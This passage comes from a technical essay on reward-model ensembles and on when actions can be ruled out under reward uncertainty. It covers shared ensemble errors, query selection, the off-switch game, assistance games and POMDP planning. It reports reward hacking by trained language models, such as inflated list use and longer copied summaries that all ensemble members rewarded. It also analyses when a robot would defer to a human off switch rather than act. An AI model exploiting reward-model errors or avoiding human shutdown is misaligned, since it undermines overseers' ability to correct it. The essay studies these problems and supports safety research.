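Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They first trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The largest had 3 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when the models picked the best summary from a larger set, they often disagreed. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same one.

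| Summaries to choose from | Same first-stage training | Different first-stage training | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

When choosing among 64 summaries, one reward model would exclude another's favourite 74% of the time if the two had different first-stage training. Larger models did not consistently agree more often. The smallest models, with 220 million parameters, agreed 59% of the time after the same first-stage training and 30% after different first-stage training. For the largest models choosing among 32 replies from a helpful assistant, the figures were 47% and 35%.

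Eisenstein and colleagues did not count exclusions, but their figures limit how many there could be. Five models form ten pairs, so the 26% agreement between models with separate first-stage training means that an average of 2.6 pairs share a favourite. Five such models must then have between 2.7 and 4.0 different favourites on average, and would exclude an average of about 60 to 61 of the 64 summaries. For models with shared first-stage training, the same calculation gives between 1.9 and 3.3 favourites. These models may exclude more summaries simply because they have more in common.

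Reward models can disagree about the best summary without either being seriously wrong. On average, the largest models scored a random summary at 0.67 and their own top-scoring summary of 64 at 2.88. Models with different first-stage training scored that same summary at 2.35, which preserves about three quarters of the improvement over a random summary. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which of several high-scoring summaries is best, so excluding another model's top choice often excludes a summary that both models score highly.

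These measurements date from 2023 and involve reward models far smaller than the largest language models of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for newer, larger reward models. Coste and colleagues did not count exclusions either.

### Errors that every member shares

Agreement is reassuring only if the members would have disagreed when they were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that language models picked up during training and that using an ensemble did not prevent:

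- Helpful-assistant models often answered with lists. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had this format, whether people preferred or rejected them. After training with the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- Models that summarized online posts wrote summaries about twice as long as before.
- The same models also copied longer passages, and the longest shared sequence of characters roughly doubled.
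- Models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries of news articles.
- These summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Most or all members of the ensemble rewarded each habit. If every member scores a list above a better answer in plain prose, the ensemble excludes the prose answer. Including mixtures of the members doesn't help, because a response that is worse under every member is worse under every mixture. Adding members that reward the same habit doesn't help either. If all members share an error that ranks the best response below a worse one on 5% of prompts, an ensemble of any size wrongly excludes the best response on at least 5%.

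Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the problem to responses unlike the training data. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far away. Training moves a language model's answers away from the examples people compared, into areas where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. By contrast, the linear confidence region is wide in directions the comparisons did not cover, but it can still fail if no feature captures what people care about.

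More varied ensembles help somewhat. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of 64 summaries, an even larger reward model preferred that pick to the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared first-stage training and 90% for one with separate first-stage training. However, the larger reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the others, so it may share some of their errors. Evaluation with a different language model showed more reward hacking.

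The concern remains in later theoretical work. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues on shared failures and warn that their formula is only as informative as the distribution of rewards it starts from. If five ensemble members share the same error, the variance of their scores can be close to zero, and every rule that relies on that variance will then treat the score as certain.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

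Since exclusions can take so many comparisons, it matters which comparisons people make. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the two responses whose difference $v$ is least covered by earlier comparisons, as measured by $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Jia uses a similar rule to generate responses that differ from those of the current language model in poorly covered directions. Both rules reduce uncertainty whether or not it affects which response is best.

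*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a method that uses a Bayesian model of the reward to find a finite set of plausibly optimal policies, then selects queries that help to choose between them. If all of these policies visit a state about equally often, learning the reward there does not help, because it changes their returns by about the same amount. Similarly, if a language model's leading answers are all equally polite, learning exactly how much people value politeness won't help identify the best one. The method also gives less priority to distinguishing policies with similar returns, since choosing the wrong one loses little return. Someone who wants to exclude actions would still need to distinguish these policies, because even a tiny difference in return makes one of them suboptimal.

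Regan and Boutilier measured how much such targeting can save. They asked simulated users whether a particular reward was at least $b$, the midpoint of its current interval, so each answer halved the interval. One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest interval. The other multiplied each interval's width by how often the current minimax-regret policy, or the policy that beats it by the most, visits the corresponding state and action. It then asked about the reward with the highest product.

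On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the second strategy reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end, compared with 15.6% for the strategy that asked about the widest interval. So proving that a policy was optimal required precise information about only a few rewards. The second strategy asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about others.

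If maximum regret is zero, one policy is optimal under every reward in the box, which also settles nearly all the exclusions. The loss from departing from this policy once is linear in the reward, changes with the reward of the action taken, and is never negative in the box, so it can be zero only on the box's boundary. If the policy takes a single action in each state, every other action is either excluded or ties for best only when some reward is exactly at one of its limits. Regan and Boutilier also found that the strategy reached a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more questions to prove that the policy was nearly optimal.

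The savings were larger in a more structured problem, in which a system divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and the maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. A strategy based on maximin asked questions about 68% of the pairs.

Targeted questions work well in these experiments because the initial box contains the true reward. With a reward-model ensemble, they can make a shared error harder to find. If the ensemble has wrongly excluded the best response, a method that compares only the remaining responses will never test it. Some comparisons should therefore test excluded responses against the ensemble's choice, but a random sample gives only limited protection. If 1% of 995 excluded responses (about ten) are better than the chosen one, a random sample of 100 has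 roughly a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

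## When an excluded action is still the right choice

An excluded action is suboptimal under every plausible reward, so it might seem that an agent should never take it. But a ban on the action follows only if we add five premises:

1. The uncertainty set contains the true reward.
2. The transition model is right.
3. The agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.
4. The agent acts optimally afterwards.
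5. Any loss of value, however small, justifies a ban.

Each of these can fail, and each failure has at least a partial remedy. Learning causes the most trouble, because the calculations described so far exclude the actions from which the agent would learn which reward is right.

### Errors in the reward set or the transition model

If all the reward models share an error, the true reward can lie outside the set. The best defense of the exclusions is that, with a sound confidence region, they are all correct with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Whether 95% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that without a ban the agent would take an excluded action that loses 0.02 if the region contains the true reward but gains 1 if it doesn't. The ban avoids a loss of 0.02 with a probability of 95% and forgoes a gain of 1 with a probability of 5%, for an average loss of 0.031. If the action lost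 0.1 instead of 0.02, the ban would gain 0.045 on average.

People's reactions are also evidence about whether the set of plausible reward functions is right. If the person whose preferences the reward is meant to represent asks for an excluded action, we should suspect that the set leaves out the correct reward function before we refuse the request.

An error in the transition model can be worse, because it can make the wrong action look optimal under every plausible reward. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. If we believe $p=0.75$, we exclude $a_2$ under every reward that ranks the good state above the bad one. If $p$ is really 0.45, $a_2$ is the best action under all of those rewards.

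We can limit the damage with the same kind of argument as for reward errors. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model may put up to a fraction $\tau$ of each action's next-state probability on the wrong states. State values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the misplaced probability changes an action's value by at most $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$ directly. Once we include the errors in later values, the total change is at most

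$$\frac{\gamma\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, this is 0.9, so the bound guarantees an exclusion only if its gap is above 1.8. An error of 0.01 in every reward can close a gap of at most 0.2.

A more precise remedy is to list the plausible pairs of reward and transition model and exclude an action only if it is suboptimal for every pair. Lutz and colleagues work with such lists of decision processes, which can differ in both reward and transitions. They consider only policies without memory, because a policy with memory could infer from the transitions it observes which process it is in, and then behave differently in each. An agent with memory may therefore have good reason to try an action that is suboptimal in every listed process, if the outcome would reveal which process is real.

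### Asking before acting

The same thing happens with rewards. In the four-action example, A is worth 0.8 under $r_1$ and 0.2 under $r_2$, D is worth 0.2 and 0.7, and the compromise B is worth 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the agent can ask which reward is true before it acts, and asking lowers its reward by 0.05. It then chooses A if the answer is $r_1$, for a total of 0.75, and D if the answer is $r_2$, for a total of 0.65. Asking is better than B under both rewards.

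Yet asking is an excluded action. An agent that knew the reward was $r_1$ would choose A at once and get 0.8, and one that knew it was $r_2$ would choose D at once and get 0.7. An agent that knew its reward was a particular mixture would also have nothing to learn by asking, and would get 0.05 less if it did. The action gap of asking is therefore exactly 0.05 under every reward in the set.

A ban on asking would make the outcome worse by each of the three criteria discussed earlier. Asking guarantees at least 0.65, whereas the best random choice among the other actions guarantees 0.543. Asking also reduces the maximum regret from 0.214 to 0.05. A Bayesian would ask whenever the probability of $r_2$ is between 10% and about 92%. At equal probabilities, the Bayesian would gain 0.15 by asking.

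The minimax argument for exclusion does not cover this plan, because it requires every plan's return to be linear in the reward. A plan's return is linear when its visit frequencies don't depend on the reward. An agent that acts on the answer chooses A under one reward and D under the other, so its visit frequencies do depend on the reward. Its return is $V^*_r-0.05$, which is convex in the reward and has kinks. The argument does cover plans that ignore the answer, but those plans give no reason to ask. For example, asking and then always choosing A returns 0.05 less than choosing A without asking, under every reward.

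Some options that look like asking for help provide no information, and a mixture of reward functions values those correctly. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained reward models on images of handwritten digits. Ten actions named a digit and earned 1 if they were right and 0 otherwise. An eleventh, which they describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. If we know the right label, asking for help earns 0.75 less than naming it. If all ten labels are equally likely, naming any one of them earns 0.1 on average, so asking for help is the best choice for that mixture.

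The researchers then showed their system pictures of clothing. Their most cautious method repeatedly sampled 20 reward models from a large ensemble and improved the policy under whichever gave it the lowest return. When it prepared a policy for one image at a time, it chose help on 89% of the clothing images, 46 times as often as policies based on a single reward model. It chose help on only 2% of ordinary digits. In this task help is a hedge, like B, and gives the agent no information about the right label.

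### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) separates the two cases by whether the agent can learn more about the reward. A mixture can replace uncertainty about the reward only if the agent can't learn more. The paper argues that an off switch lets the agent learn more, because a person who presses it provides evidence about what they want.

In a game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot has three options. It can take an action worth $U$ to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose $U$ is 1 with 70% probability and $-1$ with 30% probability. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth 0.7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for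 a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

If the robot knew $U$, waiting could at best tie with acting or switching off, so even a tiny penalty for delay would make waiting suboptimal for every known value of $U$. Yet with a penalty of 0.01, waiting is worth 0.29 more on average than acting immediately. A ban on excluded actions would then stop the robot from deferring to the person.

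Waiting is valuable only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If a coin toss operated the switch, waiting would be worth 0.2, half as much as acting immediately. Excluding waiting would then be right, since the robot would learn nothing from it.

### Keeping options open

An agent may also know that it will get more information whatever it does. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) studies assistants that share a person's reward function but have to infer what it is. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know which filling she wants, and she is at the office. The crust is the same for every pie, so the robot can make it first and ask about the filling when she gets home. Making the crust is optimal whatever Alice prefers, so none of the possible reward functions excludes it.

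Suppose we change the story so that there are three possible fillings and the robot has to buy the fruit before Alice returns. The pie she wants is worth 1, any other is worth 0, and buying all three kinds of fruit costs 0.05 more than buying one. If the robot knew what she wanted, it would buy only that fruit, so buying all three is an excluded action. But if all three pies are equally likely, buying one kind is worth 0.33 on average and buying all three is worth 0.95. Buying all three reveals nothing about Alice's tastes, but it is the better choice because the robot will learn them in time to use the right fruit.

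*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* covers a general version of this problem, in which an assistant must decide how to act before it learns the true reward. An exclusion test calculated as if the reward were already known gives the wrong answer during that period because it leaves out the value of keeping several options available.

### Plans that depend on the answers

We can fix this by letting plans specify what the agent does after each possible answer. A plan then has one return for each reward on the list. Asking and acting on the answer returns 0.75 under the first reward and 0.65 under the second. A plan's expected return is linear in the probabilities of the rewards, even though the agent's behaviour depends on which reward is true. We exclude an action if no best plan starts with it, whatever the agent believes about which reward is true. With finitely many rewards,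 answers and steps, the minimax theorem again guarantees that every plan starting with an excluded action has a better rival.

In the four-action example, this reverses the verdict on B.

| Calculation | Excluded actions |
|---|---|
| Each of the two rewards separately | B, C, asking |
| All mixtures, with no learning | C, asking |
| All beliefs, with plans that use the answer | B, C |

If the penalty for asking the question is below 0.15, the new calculation excludes B and keeps asking as an option. Between 0.15 and about 0.214, B and asking are each best under some beliefs. Above that, the calculation excludes asking and keeps B. The upper threshold equals the smallest maximum regret the agent could achieve without asking, which by the minimax theorem is also the most the answer can be worth under any belief.

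These results assume that one of the two rewards is true. If the true reward can be a mixture, as it is for patients who care about both symptoms and side effects, B can still be optimal. Someone who is sure that the two weights are equal should choose B without asking the question.

Problems in which part of the state is hidden are called *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, and here the hidden part is the reward. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gain information. The planner evaluates both by the expected return of the whole plan.

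Exact planning of this kind is slow, and a popular shortcut brings back the original mistake. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced the QMDP approximation, which averages an action's values over the possible hidden states. If the reward is what's hidden and $b_k$ is the probability of $r_k$, the score of an action is

$$\sum_k b_k\,Q^*_{r_k}(s,a).$$

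*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after one step, so the scores are an upper bound on what the agent can achieve. Suppose the agent can also wait, which carries a penalty of 0.04 and gives it no information. At equal probabilities, QMDP gives waiting a score of 0.71, asking 0.70 and B 0.55. The agent waits, remains just as uncertain, and waits again. It never asks, because asking scores 0.01 lower than waiting under every known reward.

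*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes a related method, hindsight optimization, which, like the exclusion test for mixtures, assumes that the agent's uncertainty cannot change. Under either this assumption or QMDP's, an agent has no reason to give up reward to gain information. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), a QMDP planner reduces its uncertainty only incidentally.

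Even methods that account for future answers can undervalue questions. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) considers planners that estimate an action's value from simulated runs and concentrate those runs on actions that look promising. Gathering information delays the rewards from finishing the task, so information-gathering actions often get too few runs for an accurate estimate of their value. Excluding actions based on these estimates could therefore remove useful questions.

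The methods can now handle far larger sets of rewards, at least for choosing a policy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a problem with about $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters, whereas earlier studies of assistance had about ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistant that repeatedly interacts with a person and sees only that person's actions. It measures loss against the best pair of policies in hindsight, in which the assistant responds to what the person does. Neither result proves that any particular action is excluded, because a good policy shows which actions are worth taking, while ruling out the others requires checking every belief.

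A simpler solution is to finish learning before the agent starts to act. In Regan and Boutilier's work, questions to the user are not actions in the decision process and can concern any state and action, so the agent never has to choose between exploring and earning reward. If no more information will arrive after the last question, the exclusions calculated then are valid. This doesn't work in the pie example, where Alice is unavailable until the robot has bought the fruit.

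### Later mistakes

If the other premises hold, an agent that plans perfectly never takes an excluded action in a state it reaches, so banning those actions can only affect agents that make mistakes. But an agent that makes mistakes now will probably make more later, and the action gap is calculated as if it won't.

Suppose a delivery robot can hand over a parcel at the roadside for a reward of 8 or carry it up a steep path. Taking the path earns nothing at first, but at the next step the robot earns 10 if it walks carefully and 0 if it rushes and drops the parcel. With $\gamma=0.9$, taking the path and then walking carefully is worth 9, so roadside delivery is excluded with an action gap of 1. It stays excluded even if every reward is off by up to 0.3. But roadside delivery is the better choice if the robot rushes more than one time in nine. If it rushes 20% of the time, for example, the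 path is worth only 7.2.

One reply is that a ban on all excluded actions would also forbid rushing, which loses 10 under the estimated reward and nearly as much under every other plausible one. If the ban prevents rushing, the path is worth 9 again and the robot is right to avoid the roadside. So a ban that covers every state can be justified even when banning one action alone would do harm. This reply fails if the robot drops the parcel through clumsiness that no rule can prevent, or if the ban applies only to the first decision.

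We can also calculate exclusions from the agent's actual later behaviour. If $\pi$ is the policy that it will follow, we look for a plausible reward $r$ that satisfies

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)\ge Q^\pi_r(s,b)\quad\text{for every other action } b.$$

Action $a$ can be ruled out if, under every plausible reward function, some other first step is better given that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. Because $\pi$ is fixed, the value of each first step is linear in the reward. If the plausible reward functions form a polytope, checking this takes one linear program per action instead of a mixed-integer program. However, $\pi$ is hard to predict, and further training may correct the agent's later mistakes, which would change the exclusions.

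Human error can also make waiting the worse choice. In the off-switch example, suppose the person decides correctly with probability $q$. Ignoring the loss from delay, waiting is worth $q-0.3$, which is more than the 0.4 from acting immediately only if $q$ is above 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

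### Small losses and a regret margin

The ordinary definition excludes an action however small its loss. A ban has costs of its own, such as the effort of enforcing it and the loss of an option that might be useful for reasons the reward leaves out. We can allow for these costs by requiring a minimum loss. An action is *excluded with regret margin* $m$ if its action gap is greater than $m$ under every reward in the uncertainty set:

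$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V^*_r(s)-Q^*_r(s,a)\big]>m.$$

On a compact set, $m=0$ gives the ordinary definition. The mixed-integer program for testing one action already calculates the minimum on the left, so we only need to compare that minimum with $m$ instead of zero.

A margin makes an exclusion less robust to reward error. Let $g$ be the action's gap under the estimated reward. If every reward entry may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the gap shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as shown earlier. It is certain to stay above $m$ as long as

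$$g-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}>m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{(1-\gamma)(g-m)}{2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a gap $g$ of 1, a margin $m$ of 0.4 reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.05 to 0.03. If $g$ is no larger than $m$, the action is not excluded even when the estimate is exact.

The margin needs meaningful units, because multiplying every reward by ten makes a fixed margin ten times easier to exceed. For comparisons between responses, the Bradley-Terry formula provides a natural scale. If we want to exclude a response only when people would prefer some alternative more than 75% of the time, the margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

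Small losses can also add up, as they do in the example with the good and bad states. If an agent loses at most the margin $m$ at each step, its total loss is at most $m/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100m$ when $\gamma=0.99$. To keep the total within $L$, we would set $m$ to $(1-\gamma)L$.

A margin also helps with the other premises. Asking has an action gap of exactly 0.05, so a margin of 0.05 or more keeps it off the excluded list, even if we don't consider plans that depend on the answer. The same goes for buying all three fruits. A question that lowers reward by more than the margin would still be excluded, however useful its answer.

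Let $\eta$ be the most value the agent could lose through later mistakes, starting from any next state and under any plausible reward. An action that would be best with perfect later behaviour is still worth at least $V^*_r(s)-\gamma\eta$. If $a$ is excluded with margin $\gamma\eta$, it is worth less than that even if the agent makes no later mistakes, so the agent always has a better option. The delivery robot loses up to 2 by rushing 20% of the time, so the required margin is 1.8, or slightly more to allow for reward error. The roadside's gap is only 1, so it would not be excluded with this margin.

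### Dangerous actions that remain possibly optimal

Even if all five premises hold, we can't assume an action is permitted just because it isn't excluded. Suppose a dangerous action is worth 1 under $r_1$ and $-100$ under $r_2$, and a safe alternative is worth 0.9 under both. The dangerous action is best under $r_1$, so no set of reward functions that contains $r_1$ excludes it. A Bayesian would choose it only if the probability of $r_1$ were at least 99.9%.

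This problem gets worse the less we know, because a larger set of plausible reward functions rules out fewer actions, or none. An agent allowed to do anything not ruled out would have the most freedom when its developers knew least about what people want.

A separate test can catch such actions. Exclusion depends on the smallest action gap over the plausible rewards, but here we need the largest:

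$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V^*_r(s)-Q^*_r(s,a)\big].$$

This maximum is 100.9 for the dangerous action and 0.1 for the safe one, so a limit of 1 would forbid only the dangerous action. In a one-step problem with a polytope of rewards, solving one linear program per rival action gives the maximum.

The limit can't be too strict. In the four-action example, even B can lose 0.3, so any limit below 0.3 forbids all four actions, and so does the veto rule, which is a limit of zero. If the agent can ask which reward is true, it can meet a limit of 0.05, because asking never loses more than that.

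The limit also doesn't account for how likely each reward is. If $r_2$ had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the dangerous action would have an expected advantage of nearly 0.1 over the safe one, and the limit would still rule it out. Developers who don't trust their probabilities may accept losing that advantage. But the test works only if at least one plausible reward penalizes the harm. If every reward in the set gives the dangerous action a value of 1, its largest gap is zero and the limit allows it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues make a similar point about robust policies, which behave cautiously only if they guard against the right kind of uncertainty.
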